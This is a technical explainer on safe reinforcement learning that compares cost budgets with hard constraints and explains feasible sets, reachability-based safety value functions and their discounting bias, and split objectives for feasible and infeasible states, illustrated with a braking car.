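# Splitting objectives between feasible and infeasible states in reach-avoid reinforcement learning

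## Safe states, feasible states and cost budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a rule that the agent must keep while it collects reward, such as keeping a drone clear of walls or a robot arm within its torque limits. One family of methods changes the agent's objective depending on whether it can still keep the rule. If the agent can keep the rule indefinitely, it maximizes reward without ever breaking it. If a breach has become unavoidable, the agent ignores reward and limits the breach or returns to safety. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) formulated this split for agents that learn by acting, in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) extended it to agents that learn from recorded data, in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*.

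At every step the agent is in a *state*, a set of numbers that describes its situation, such as the position and speed of a car. It takes an *action*, such as braking at a certain strength. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step served the task. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. The sequence of states from a starting point is a *trajectory*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Most methods shrink later rewards with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over starting states and random outcomes.

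A second function of the state, the *constraint function* h, expresses the safety rule. It is at most 0 when the rule holds and positive when the agent breaks it, and larger positive values mean worse violations. For a rule about keeping a distance, h could be the required distance minus the actual one. *Cost* is a cruder signal that is zero while the rule holds and positive otherwise. Yu and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every step in violation, whereas Zheng and colleagues usually use the larger of h and 0, so worse violations have a higher cost. Under both definitions, the cost is zero whether the agent barely satisfies the rule or satisfies it by a wide margin, but h is different in the two cases.

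### The budget and what it averages away

The standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "constrained" means that the agent must hold down one total while it raises another:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le l .$$

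Here π is the policy, r the reward, c the cost, and l the *cost budget*, a limit that the user sets before training. This formulation is appealing partly because expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the same methods can estimate both. A common solution gives the cost a learned weight, the multiplier, which rises while the policy's expected total cost is above l and falls while it is below l.

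This is a *soft constraint*, which limits violation on average. Suppose a car must stay behind a line, the cost of each step is the number of metres the car is over the line, and the budget is 5. A policy produces one of two 100-step trajectories with equal probability. In the first, the car never crosses the line, so the total cost is 0. In the second, it stays behind the line for 99 steps, then ends up 8 m over it on the last step and hits a truck, for a total cost of 8. Without discounting, the expected total cost is 4, so the policy is within budget even though half of its drives end in a collision. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the cost of the late violation shrinks to about 3, and the expected cost to about 1.5.

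The sum can obscure a collision by spreading it across drives and across the steps of a single drive. Yu and colleagues object mainly to the spreading across steps. They argue that a vehicle has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, and that a good average distance is not enough because a collision takes only one step. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that even an optimal policy for the constrained problem can violate the safety requirement on individual trajectories, so better training would not fix this. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) count the lack of a guarantee of lasting safety as the main drawback of the framework, since any positive budget allows some violation.

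Cost budgets are still useful for quantities that add up, such as fuel use and wear, where a limit on the total is the natural rule, but they are a poor fit for collisions.

A *hard constraint* requires h ≤ 0 at every step of every trajectory. In principle, a user can impose one by setting the budget to zero, because cost is never negative and an expected total of zero therefore rules out any violation. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), treats the two requirements as equivalent. In practice, the agent works with a learned estimate of the total, and Zheng and colleagues note that approximation errors make an exact zero hard to obtain, so very few policies pass the test. Even a perfect estimate would leave a harder problem, which is that in some states no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the hard-constrained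 problem has no solution there.

### A car and a line

A car drives straight towards a line that it must not cross. Its state is its distance to the line, d, and its speed, v. Its action is how hard to brake, up to 5 m/s². The constraint function is h = −d, which is negative in front of the line and positive beyond it. Under full braking, a car at speed v stops after v²/(2 × 5) metres, so at 10 m/s it needs 10 m.

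At that speed, a car 12 m from the line can stop 2 m short of it by braking fully. A car 8 m from the line will overshoot it by at least 2 m under any policy. Both states are *safe* because the rule holds at present, with h at −12 and −8. Only the first is *feasible*, which means that at least one policy can keep the rule forever from there. The second is *infeasible*, which means that every policy eventually breaks the rule.

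The value of h doesn't show whether a state is feasible, because h depends only on distance, while feasibility also depends on speed. At 5 m/s the car needs only 2.5 m to stop, so 8 m is plenty. The safety value function accounts for the whole path ahead by taking the worst value of h along it.

The example adapts an emergency-braking task from Yang and colleagues, in which a vehicle brakes at up to 10 m/s² before a fixed obstacle. It replaces the obstacle with a line because a car can drive over a line, and how far it crosses measures the violation. If the car brakes fully as soon as it is 8 m away, it stops 2 m past the line. If it brakes 0.2 seconds later, it rolls another 2 m first and stops 4 m past the line. Some actions are therefore better than others even in an infeasible state.

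A state is feasible if at least one policy can keep the rule for ever from there, but other policies may still break the rule from the same state. Under a policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes at least 25 m, so a vehicle that starts 12 m from the line overshoots it by at least 13 m. That state is feasible, but it lies outside this policy's *own feasible set*, which contains the states from which the policy keeps the rule for ever. The *largest feasible set* contains all feasible states, so it includes every policy's own feasible set.

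Yang and colleagues demonstrate a similar loss with a controller that can brake at full force but plans only a few 0.1-second steps ahead. When the controller checked the collision rule over a short horizon, some drives that began in feasible states ended in a crash because the planner detected the danger too late to brake. When it checked ten steps, its feasible set covered nearly all of the largest one. Ten steps were enough for that car at the speeds tested, but a faster or heavier vehicle might need many more. A value covering the entire future removes this dependence on a well-chosen horizon.

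These definitions assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, an assumption Yu and colleagues make explicitly. When outcomes are random, "can keep the rule for ever" is a much stricter requirement. Terminology also varies between authors. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use "safe set" to mean the largest feasible set, so a car 8 m from the line at 10 m/s is outside their safe set but inside that of Yu and colleagues.

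Under the split objective, the policy maximizes expected return in feasible states, subject to the hard constraint that it never breaks the rule. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and minimizes future violation.

At 12 m, the car may coast for another 0.2 seconds if coasting earns reward, but at 8 m it immediately brakes with full force. Neither rule uses a cost budget, which is an advantage because the right budget tends to differ from task to task.

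### Two meanings of "reach-avoid"

Researchers use "reach-avoid" for both a kind of task and a kind of value function, and one can appear without the other.

In a reach-avoid task, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their method on such a task, in which an agent heads for a goal region between hazards. Many robotics tasks take this form because staying safe is not enough. Hsu and colleagues contrast safety with *liveness*, the eventual completion of the goal, and observe that a robot can usually stay safe by not moving.

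As a value function, it means a single number whose sign covers both goal and hazard. Hsu and colleagues start from two functions of the state: l, which is at most 0 inside the target (and has nothing to do with the budget l above), and g, which is positive inside the failure set, the states to avoid. For a given trajectory they compute

$$\min_{\tau}\,\max\Big\{\,l(s_\tau),\ \max_{\kappa\le\tau} g(s_\kappa)\Big\}.$$

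For each time τ, the inner maximum is the worst hazard reading so far. The outer maximum compares it with the target reading at τ, so the result is at most 0 only if the agent is in the target at τ and has met no hazard on the way. The minimum then selects the best τ. Suppose the target reading l is 5, 2 and −1 over three steps, while the hazard reading g is −3, −1 and −2. The candidate values are 5, 2 and −1, so the minimum is −1 and the trajectory succeeds. If the second g were +1, the candidates would be 5, 2 and 1. The agent would still reach the target, but the minimum would be positive because of the earlier collision. The value of a state is the lowest such minimum that any choice of actions can achieve. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) proposes a different function for judging whether the agent can reach the target safely,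 with time discounting built into its definition, and reports that the resulting policy tends to reach the target quickly.

This combined value cannot stand in for feasibility, because an infeasible state can pass the reach-avoid test and a feasible one can fail it. If the car is 8 m from the line at 10 m/s and the target is a checkpoint 5 m ahead, the car reaches the checkpoint before it crosses the line. The state passes because the test does not cover what happens after the car reaches the target, but it is infeasible because the car cannot avoid crossing the line a moment later. If the car is instead 12 m from the line and the goal is beyond the line, the car can reach the goal or stay behind the line for ever, but not both. This state is feasible but fails the test. Hsu and colleagues describe both cases in general terms and count the first as useful for some purposes, such as requiring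 a vehicle to become visible to cross traffic before it enters an intersection.

Most methods with a split objective handle reach-avoid tasks without a reach-avoid value function. Their safety value is *avoid-only*, meaning it covers the hazard but not the goal, which enters through the reward. Li and colleagues, for instance, test their method on a simulated quadrotor that has to settle in a goal region without hitting obstacles, and the learned safety value identifies only the states from which the quadrotor can avoid a collision. Under an avoid-only value, a car parked behind the line forever is entirely satisfactory, so whether the agent ever reaches the goal depends on how well the designer wrote the reward.

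### Learning online and offline

An agent learns *online* when it acts in its environment, or in a simulator, and improves its policy from the results. It has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them will break the rule during training. An agent learns *offline* when it has only a fixed dataset of recorded steps and cannot try anything. Training then endangers nobody, and only the finished policy has to be safe. The *behavior policy* is whatever produced the records, whether one policy or a mixture of drivers and programs. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) assume in their typical set-up that the behavior policy is unknown and that its records include both safe and unsafe trajectories. The main difficulty offline is the *out-of-distribution action*, one that the behavior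 policy never or hardly ever took in a given state. If every recorded driver braked before the line and none swerved, the estimated danger of swerving is a guess, and a search for the least dangerous action will favor actions whose danger was guessed too low. An online agent would swerve, cross the line and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot, so offline methods also keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy, which adds a third demand to reward and safety.

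## How a safety value function marks the feasible states

Yu and colleagues define the safety value function of a policy π as the largest value of h on the trajectory that follows from a state s:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,\ \text{actions chosen by } \pi .$$

V_h^π(s) is a maximum, so it is at most 0 exactly when every value it is taken over is at most 0, which means that π never violates the constraint when starting from s. The states where this holds form the feasible set of π.

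The best value that any policy can achieve from s is

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

The optimal safety value V_h* of a state is at most 0 exactly when some policy can satisfy the safety constraint forever from that state, so the states with V_h* ≤ 0 make up the largest feasible set.

For the car, the safest policy is full braking, and h = −d is largest where the car comes to rest. V_h* is therefore the stopping distance minus the gap, v²/10 − d. At 10 m/s, it is −2 when the car is 12 m from the line and +2 when it is 8 m away. At 5 m/s and 8 m, it is −5.5. The sign shows whether the state is feasible, and the magnitude is the spare room or unavoidable overshoot in metres. At 10 m/s and 12 m, the policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² has a value of +13, although V_h* is −2.

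To compare actions, the agent uses the action version, Q_h(s, a), which is the worst value of h if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. Q_h* assumes the safest policy afterwards. At 12 m and 10 m/s, braking fully has a Q_h* of −2, while coasting for 0.2 seconds uses up 2 m and has a Q_h* of 0, so both actions are permissible. At 11 m, braking has a Q_h* of −1 and coasting has a Q_h* of +1, so coasting would take the agent from a feasible state to an infeasible one.

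Some authors, including Ganai and colleagues in their survey, define h so that it is never negative. The feasible set stays the same, but every feasible state then has a value of 0, so the value no longer indicates the safety margin.

### From a grid to a recursion

The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that computes such a value in continuous time by solving a partial differential equation. The classical version also includes a disturbance, such as wind, and assumes the worst case at every moment. Engineers usually solve the equation on a grid of states, which takes far more computation with each added dimension. At 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two numbers need 10,000 points, and a system with six numbers needs a trillion. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have deployed the grid approach on systems with at most six dimensions.

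Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can estimate the value from experience instead, and trained on simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. Reinforcement learning usually estimates sums, and it does so one step at a time: the return from a state is the present reward plus the discounted return from the next state. A maximum splits in the same way. The worst value on a path is either the value at its first state or the worst value on the rest:

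$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\ V_h^\pi(s')\},$$

where s′ is the state that follows s under π. For the safest policy, the agent cannot change h(s), since it is already in s, but it can choose where to go next:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h^*(s')\}.$$

The optimal version is due to Fisac and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues extended it to an arbitrary policy.

A car 8 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s brakes fully. After one second it is 0.5 m from the line, and after two it stops 2 m past it. The values of h at these three times are −8, −0.5 and +2. Calculated backwards, the value is 2 at the stop, max{−0.5, 2} = 2 one second earlier, and max{−8, 2} = 2 at the start. The recursion carries the final overshoot back to the starting state, where the car still seems to have plenty of room.

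Solving the optimal recursion gives the largest feasible set, but the accompanying policy is overcautious because it always takes the action with the lowest Q_h*. A car 60 m from the line at 10 m/s has a value of −50. Coasting for 0.2 seconds would raise that to −48, which is just as acceptable under the rule, but a policy that minimizes the value brakes at once and stops 50 m short. The car then stays there, because driving forward can only raise the value. Yu and colleagues make the same point with a robot arm that should catch objects as quickly as it can within its torque limits. The arm needs the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible set, and can choose its actions for speed anywhere further inside.

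Some earlier methods handled this by training two policies, one purely for safety and one for reward, and switching between them. Yu and colleagues train one policy for both purposes, so they use the recursion for a given policy to measure how safe that policy is. However, a positive V_h^π can mean either that the state is infeasible or that the state is feasible but the policy is bad. The weakly braking car's value of +13 at 12 m, for example, results from a bad policy in a feasible state. V_h* is therefore needed to decide which objective applies in a state, and V_h^π to check whether a policy respects the constraint.

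### Why learning adds a discount

To learn a value from a recursion, the agent starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the result of evaluating the right-hand side. This can fail for both recursions above. For a car parked 2 m in front of the line, the next state is the same as the current one, so the recursion becomes V = max{−2, V}. Every V ≥ −2 solves this equation. If the initial guess is +10, every update returns +10, and the agent wrongly predicts that the parked car will cross the line.

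The usual recursion for returns does not have this defect because its discount factor makes it a *contraction*, an update that shrinks the largest gap between any two estimates by a fixed factor each time. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the missing contraction as the reason why Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount factor into the safety recursion as well:

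$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ V(s')\}.$$

Suppose two estimates V and W differ by at most δ at any state. In one update, both use the same term (1 − γ)h(s), so it adds no difference. Each estimate also takes the larger of h(s) and its value at the next state. Those values differ by at most δ, so the maxima do too, and multiplying by γ reduces the bound to γδ. The same bound holds if the update takes a minimum over actions, because the minima also differ by at most δ. Because γ is less than 1, repeated updates bring all initial guesses to the same solution. For the parked car, the initial guess of +10 becomes −2 + 12γⁿ after n updates. At γ = 0.99, this turns negative at update 179 and continues towards the correct value of −2. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states this contraction result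 for action values.

In practice, the agent updates its estimate for one state at a time instead of sweeping over all states. It computes the right-hand side from a single experienced step and moves the estimate part of the way toward that value. Yu and colleagues train a neural network for Q_h with this value as the target, minimizing the squared error.

### What the discount does to the boundary

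The discounted solution is no longer the worst value on the path. Suppose h is −1 at every step until a violation of size 1 arrives k steps later, after which nothing worse happens. At the violation the value is 1. One step earlier it is −(1 − γ) + γ × 1 = 2γ − 1, and each further step back multiplies the value's distance from −1 by γ. With k steps to go, the value is

$$V = 2\gamma^k - 1 .$$

The correct value is 1 for every k. At γ = 0.99, the formula gives about +0.01 for k = 68 and just below 0 for k = 69. From k = 69 on, the backup marks an infeasible state as feasible, even with a perfect estimate and unlimited training.

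*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The value in this example is then an average over two outcomes. The episode lasts until the violation with probability γ^k, and otherwise it ends at −1. This probability falls below one half at 69 steps. Discounting therefore brings averaging back into a method meant to replace averages with a worst case, though this average is milder than the sum of costs.

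The bias also depends on the size of the margin relative to the violation. If h is −10 beforehand and the violation is still 1, the value is 11γ^k − 10, which turns negative at k = 10. The bias is worse when the constraint function has large magnitudes deep in the safe region and small ones just past the limit, as many distance-based functions do.

The length of a time step also affects the label. The car at 8 m and 10 m/s has a true value of +2. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, its discounted value under full braking is about +1.3, so the label is still correct. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the same braking takes 200 steps instead of 20, and the value falls to about −2.4, which makes the label wrong. At this speed, the true boundary is 10 m from the line, but the discounted boundary is at about 9.3 m with the longer step and 5.6 m with the shorter one. Every car between the discounted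 boundary and 10 m gets the wrong label.

Discounting can lower the value but cannot raise it, because the backup mixes in h(s), which is never larger than max{h(s), V(s′)}. The exact discounted set therefore contains every feasible state, plus some infeasible ones. Raising γ towards 1 removes the infeasible states in the limit, as *λ-Reachability* notes, but slows the contraction. Shrinking an initial error to 1% of its size takes about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. The user no longer has to choose a cost budget but still has to choose γ, and the right choice depends on how many steps in advance a violation can become unavoidable.

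### The reach-avoid value errs on the other side

The reach-avoid value of Hsu and colleagues, whose sign covers both a goal and a hazard, follows a recursion with one extra term:

$$V(s) = \max\{g(s),\ \min\{l(s),\ \min_a V(s')\}\}.$$

Here g is the hazard function, which corresponds to h, and l is the target function. Taking the minimum with l removes the effect of any hazard after the system reaches the target. Leaving l out gives the avoid-only recursion.

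This recursion isn't a contraction either, and Hsu and colleagues add a discount by the same device:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\{g(s),\ \min\{l(s),\ \min_a V(s')\}\}.$$

The extra term has the opposite effect in the reach-avoid case, because an episode that ends before the agent reaches the target looks like a failure, while an avoid-only episode that ends before the violation looks like a success. Since max{l, g} is never smaller than the term it is mixed with, discounting can only raise the value. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set lies inside the true reach-avoid set for every γ and, under mild conditions, approaches it as γ goes to 1. They note that the earlier safety-only version has no such guarantee.

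They also compared the reach-avoid objective with a sum of costs, using a particle that drifts upwards at constant speed and can only steer sideways. The sum produced a decent set only when the collision penalty was well chosen. When two thin obstacles blocked the middle of the field, policies trained on the sum failed to get around them, while the reach-avoid version was right nearly everywhere. This supports using a maximum instead of a sum, independently of how the discount behaves.

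The guarantee holds for the exact solution of the discounted equation, but a neural network only approximates that solution. Hsu and colleagues counted false successes, which are states that the network labelled as safe and able to reach the target but from which the learned policy failed. For a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only turn, the rate was 6.6% with a tight turning circle and 7.9% with a wide one. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. The exact solution would produce none of these dangerous errors, so on these tasks approximation mattered more than the direction of the discount's bias. To correct the labels, they simulated the learned policy from the state in question and used the outcome as the label instead of the network's output. For the turning car, this brought false successes to zero by construction, provided the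 simulator is accurate.

### Discounts that leave the sign alone

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the 2019 approach for inserting the discount ad hoc. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, place it elsewhere, so that it shrinks future values but never mixes them with the present one. They work out the theory for reaching a target and describe the avoid case as entirely analogous. For a safety value, the analogous backup would be

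$$V(s) \leftarrow \max\{h(s),\ \gamma \min_a V(s')\},$$

whose solution is the largest value of γ^t h(s_t) on the path under the safest policy. Since γ^t is positive, it cannot change the sign of any term, and a violation at any distance keeps the value above 0. The contraction argument carries over with the same factor γ. In the example with h = −1 and a violation of size 1, the value with k steps to go is γ^k, so at 69 steps it is about +0.5, where the 2019 backup gives a number just below zero.

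The drawback is that the value no longer shows how close a feasible state is to the boundary. For the car parked 2 m short of the line, the terms are −2, −2γ, −2γ² and so on, which rise towards 0, so the value is 0. A car parked 50 m short also gets 0, as does every other feasible state if its future has no end. A doomed state with 500 steps to go gets 0.99^500, or about 0.007. The boundary is still correct, but locating it requires estimates accurate enough to distinguish 0.007 from 0. This is a serious difficulty in practice, given the error rates that Hsu and colleagues measured with neural networks.

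El-Hajj and colleagues report close agreement with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions in numerical experiments. Their training method computes its targets by simulating a known model of the system, and they concede that it is closer to approximate dynamic programming than to reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The operator has not yet been shown to perform as well when an agent has only sampled steps.

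In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) also object to the shrinking margin. They replace the discounted value with a sequence of sets. The first, K₀, contains all states in which the rule holds now. Each further set K_{k+1} keeps the states in K_k from which some action leads back into K_k, so K_k contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for the next k steps. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the car at 8 m and 10 m/s can stay behind the line for five steps but not six, so its state is in K₅ but not K₆. Wang and Zhang prove that, under standard continuity conditions, the sets shrink to the largest feasible set.

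A state is either in a set or out of it, so the learning targets remain 0 and 1 however far ahead the violation is. If the computation stops after finitely many rounds, the set still includes doomed states from which the violation can be delayed for more steps than there were rounds. The 2019 discount errs in the same direction, but here the number of rounds determines how far ahead violations are ruled out. After 100 rounds, an exact computation has removed every state that must break the rule within 100 steps, whatever the size of h. Wang and Zhang learn the sets from recorded data, which adds the problem of actions that the data do not cover.

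### A test against a known answer

For small systems, researchers can compute the true feasible set on a grid and compare a learned one with it. Fisac and colleagues checked their formulation this way against analytic and numerical solutions. Yu and colleagues did the same in 2022 with the double integrator, a body on a straight track whose state is its position and velocity and whose action is an acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. Position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5.

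The system is the braking car with a position limit at each end. The car needs a distance of v² to stop from speed v. To stop in time, a car at position 4 can move towards the upper limit at a speed of at most 1, although the safety rule allows speeds up to 5. Across all positions, only about 42% of the safe states are feasible, so a method that confused the two would be visibly wrong.

Yu and colleagues computed the largest feasible set with a numerical toolbox for Hamilton-Jacobi problems, and the learned set matched it closely. Since the learned set was the trained policy's own feasible set, the match also means that the policy gave up almost none of the largest one. They compared this result with two controllers that plan ahead using a model of the system. One required each plan to satisfy a condition at its end and recovered the set with some discretization error. The other used a hand-designed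 barrier function to limit how fast the body could approach the edge of the safe region, and it found a clearly smaller set.

Yu and colleagues present the comparison as a plot, without an error rate. The plot can rule out a gross mistake, but a thin strip of wrongly labelled states along the boundary would be hard to see, and discounting causes errors there when a violation is slight. The test also has only two dimensions. Hsu and colleagues could not compare their lunar lander's value with a ground truth because its six dimensions were too many.

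## The split objective and why its halves can be separated

Yu and colleagues write the whole design as a single optimization problem:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[V^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s\in S_f} - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s\notin S_f}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s)\le 0 \ \text{ for every } s\in S_f\cap S_0 .$$

S_f is the largest feasible set. The distribution d₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and S₀ contains every state for which that probability is above zero. V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s, and V_h^π(s) is its safety value from s. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in its subscript is true and 0 otherwise. A feasible starting state therefore adds its return to the total, and an infeasible one subtracts its worst violation. The constraint applies only to the feasible starting states.

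Suppose the car always starts at 10 m/s, half the time from 12 m before the line and half the time from 8 m, and earns 1 point for each 0.2-second step in which it holds this speed. From 12 m it can hold its speed for one step, then brake fully and stop exactly at the line, for a return of 1 and a V_h of 0. Holding speed for two steps would earn 2 points but take the car 2 m over the line, so the constraint excludes that policy whatever it earns. From 8 m, V_h is 2 if the car brakes at once and 4 if it holds its speed for one step first.

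A policy that holds its speed for one step from 12 m and brakes at once from 8 m scores ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5. If it also held its speed from 8 m, it would score −1.5, because the objective counts the extra 2 m of overshoot but not the extra point.

The formula adds points to metres, so the relative weight of its two terms depends on the units. Measuring h in centimetres, for example, would multiply the second term by 100 and leave the first unchanged. This doesn't affect an exact solution, because one policy can achieve the best possible value in both terms at once.

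### What a hard constraint leaves open

A simpler problem would maximize expected return subject to V_h ≤ 0 at every starting state. If the car can start 8 m from the line at 10 m/s, no policy satisfies that constraint. The problem then has no solution, so it doesn't define what the car should do even at 12 m. Zheng and colleagues impose the constraint state by state, which keeps the problem solvable at 12 m but not at 8 m. The car still needs an action at 8 m, so the policy needs a separate objective there.

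In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues state as a lemma that the hard-constrained problem is "equivalent" to the split one, citing a proposition by Yu and colleagues instead of giving a proof. Read literally, the lemma is false whenever an infeasible starting state exists, because the hard-constrained problem then has no solution while the split one does. If every starting state is feasible, the lemma is true but trivial, since the infeasible term disappears.

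The cited proposition concerns a third problem, in which the policy pays for violations. Each starting state has its own price λ(s) per unit of V_h, which can rise to a cap λ_max:

$$\min_\pi \max_{0\le\lambda\le\lambda_{\max}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[-V^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\big].$$

This formula doesn't depend on S_f, so it can be used during training, when the feasible set is still unknown. In a feasible state, a large enough multiplier λ makes the penalty for a violation exceed any reward gained from it. In an infeasible state, V_h is positive under every policy, so the expression is always largest when λ is at its upper limit, λ_max. At 8 m, braking at once gives a net penalty of 2λ_max and holding speed for one step gives 4λ_max − 1, so braking is better if λ_max is above 0.5. As λ_max goes to infinity, no finite reward can outweigh extra violation, and Yu and colleagues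 prove that the solution approaches that of the split problem.

According to the proposition, the split objective is therefore the limit of a hard constraint as the penalty for violating it grows. The proposition assumes that each problem has a unique optimal policy, which is often untrue. For example, once the car has stopped 2 m past the line, V_h is 2 whether it stands still or reverses. The penalized problem then selects whichever option gives more reward, while the split objective accepts both. This difference matters little, because the penalized solution also solves the split problem.

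A more serious gap is that the limit depends on which quantity the designer penalises. Total cost and worst h express the same hard constraint, but they can rank policies differently in infeasible states. Suppose one manoeuvre leaves the car 2 m over the line for ten steps, and another takes it 3 m over for one step. The first has the smaller peak, but if cost is measured in metres over the line, its total is 20, compared with 3 for the second.

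The lemma in Zheng and colleagues' paper penalizes total cost, but the proposition it rests on penalizes the worst value of h. The main text also starts with total cost in infeasible states and later replaces it with the worst value of h. The hard constraint gives no basis for choosing between the two penalties, because in an infeasible state the policy violates it whichever penalty it minimizes.

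The objective for infeasible states is therefore a design decision. Yu and colleagues justify theirs by calling it meaningless to optimize return where a violation is certain. This argument is persuasive for collisions, but if a robot arm has to exceed its torque limit by 1% for one step, a designer might reasonably want it to finish its task anyway. The method of Zheng and colleagues is unaffected, because it uses the split objective and doesn't depend on the equivalence.

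### Why neither half disturbs the other

To prove their proposition, Yu and colleagues divide the optimization into one part for feasible starting states and one for infeasible ones, because a policy chooses its action separately in each state. This reason is not quite enough, since the return from 12 m depends on the actions in every later state on the path. If that path ran through infeasible states, the actions there would have to serve both objectives. The division works because the paths allowed from feasible states never enter infeasible ones.

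If a policy satisfies the constraint from a feasible starting state, it keeps h at or below 0 forever. The same holds from the state s_t that the agent reaches after t steps, so s_t is feasible by definition. The path therefore never leaves the feasible set, and neither the return nor the safety value of the starting state depends on what the policy does in infeasible states.

The hard constraint also becomes a restriction on single actions. In each feasible state, the policy may take only actions with Q_h* ≤ 0. Such an action leads to another feasible state, where the same restriction applies, so h stays at or below 0 at every step. Zheng and colleagues use this form of the constraint in their method. The restriction leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fewer actions to choose from. In a finite problem of this kind, one policy is best from every state, so that policy is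 optimal whatever the probabilities in d₀.

A path from an infeasible state can enter the feasible set, for example when a car that has crossed the line reverses. Such a path must break the rule h ≤ 0 before it enters. If h had stayed at or below 0 until then, some policy could have kept it there afterward, and the starting state would have been feasible.

After the path enters the feasible set, a policy that keeps the rule there adds only values of h at or below 0. The maximum is already positive by then, so the later steps cannot change it. When the car starts at 8 m and brakes fully, h rises from −8 to +2, where the car stops. If the car then reverses to 5 m behind the line, h falls to −5, but V_h stays at 2 because only the actions in infeasible states determined it.

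A designer could therefore solve the two problems separately and combine the results, using the best permitted actions in feasible states and the safest actions in all others. The combined policy achieves both optimal values, so it doesn't matter whether h is in metres or centimetres.

The argument assumes deterministic outcomes and an infeasible objective that ignores what happens after recovery. Total cost would also work as the infeasible objective, since it stops growing once the agent is back in the feasible set and satisfies the constraint. If the objective also included rewards after recovery, the best way out of the infeasible set would depend on how much reward the policy could collect in the feasible set, though the feasible half would still be independent of the infeasible one.

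A cost budget does not allow this separation. The usual constraint limits expected cost over all starting states together, so a policy that incurs less cost from some states may incur more from others. Whether a violation from one state is acceptable then depends on how the policy behaves from all the others.

### Where the halves meet in practice

So far the policy has been a table with an independent entry for every state. A neural network computes all its actions from one set of parameters, so an update that makes the car brake harder at 8 m can also change its action at 12 m.

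In an extreme case, the network can't distinguish the two starting states. It must then hold its speed for one step from both or brake at once from both. The scores depend on how often the car starts from 8 m and on the unit of h:

| Share of starts at 8 m | Unit of h | Hold speed for one step | Brake at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | metres | −1.5 | −1 |
| 1 in 10 | metres | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | centimetres | −39.1 | −20 |

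If the starts are split equally, braking scores better. If only one start in ten is at 8 m, holding speed scores better, but measuring h in centimetres then makes braking better again. The starting probabilities and the unit didn't affect the exact solution, but now they determine what the car does. Real networks can distinguish more than this one can, but any limit on what they can represent creates a milder version of the same trade-off.

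An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that this limit matters. Their method, FISOR, uses a diffusion model as its policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in several steps and can represent very different actions for similar states. They replaced it with a simpler network that outputs one average action with random variation around it, and compared the two on six simulated car tasks. They measured normalized cost, which is an episode's cost divided by a cost limit, so values below 1 count as safe. For these tasks, they chose a deliberately strict limit of 10. Normalized cost was higher with the simpler network on every task, ranging from 0.72 to 4.45, compared with 0.26 to 0.89 for the diffusion model. The simpler network exceeded the cost limit on five of the six tasks.

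Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase to the simpler network's difficulty fitting the data both inside and outside the feasible region. This is plausible, but a diffusion model is also better at fitting data in which drivers acted differently in the same state, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

A version trained without the infeasible half, by giving recorded actions in infeasible states a weight of zero, had a normalized cost of at least 3.1 on five of the six tasks and stayed below the limit on only one. The agent evidently reached some infeasible states, whether at the start of an episode or through its own mistakes. If every episode had started in a feasible state and the policy had followed the rule exactly, removing that half would have changed nothing.

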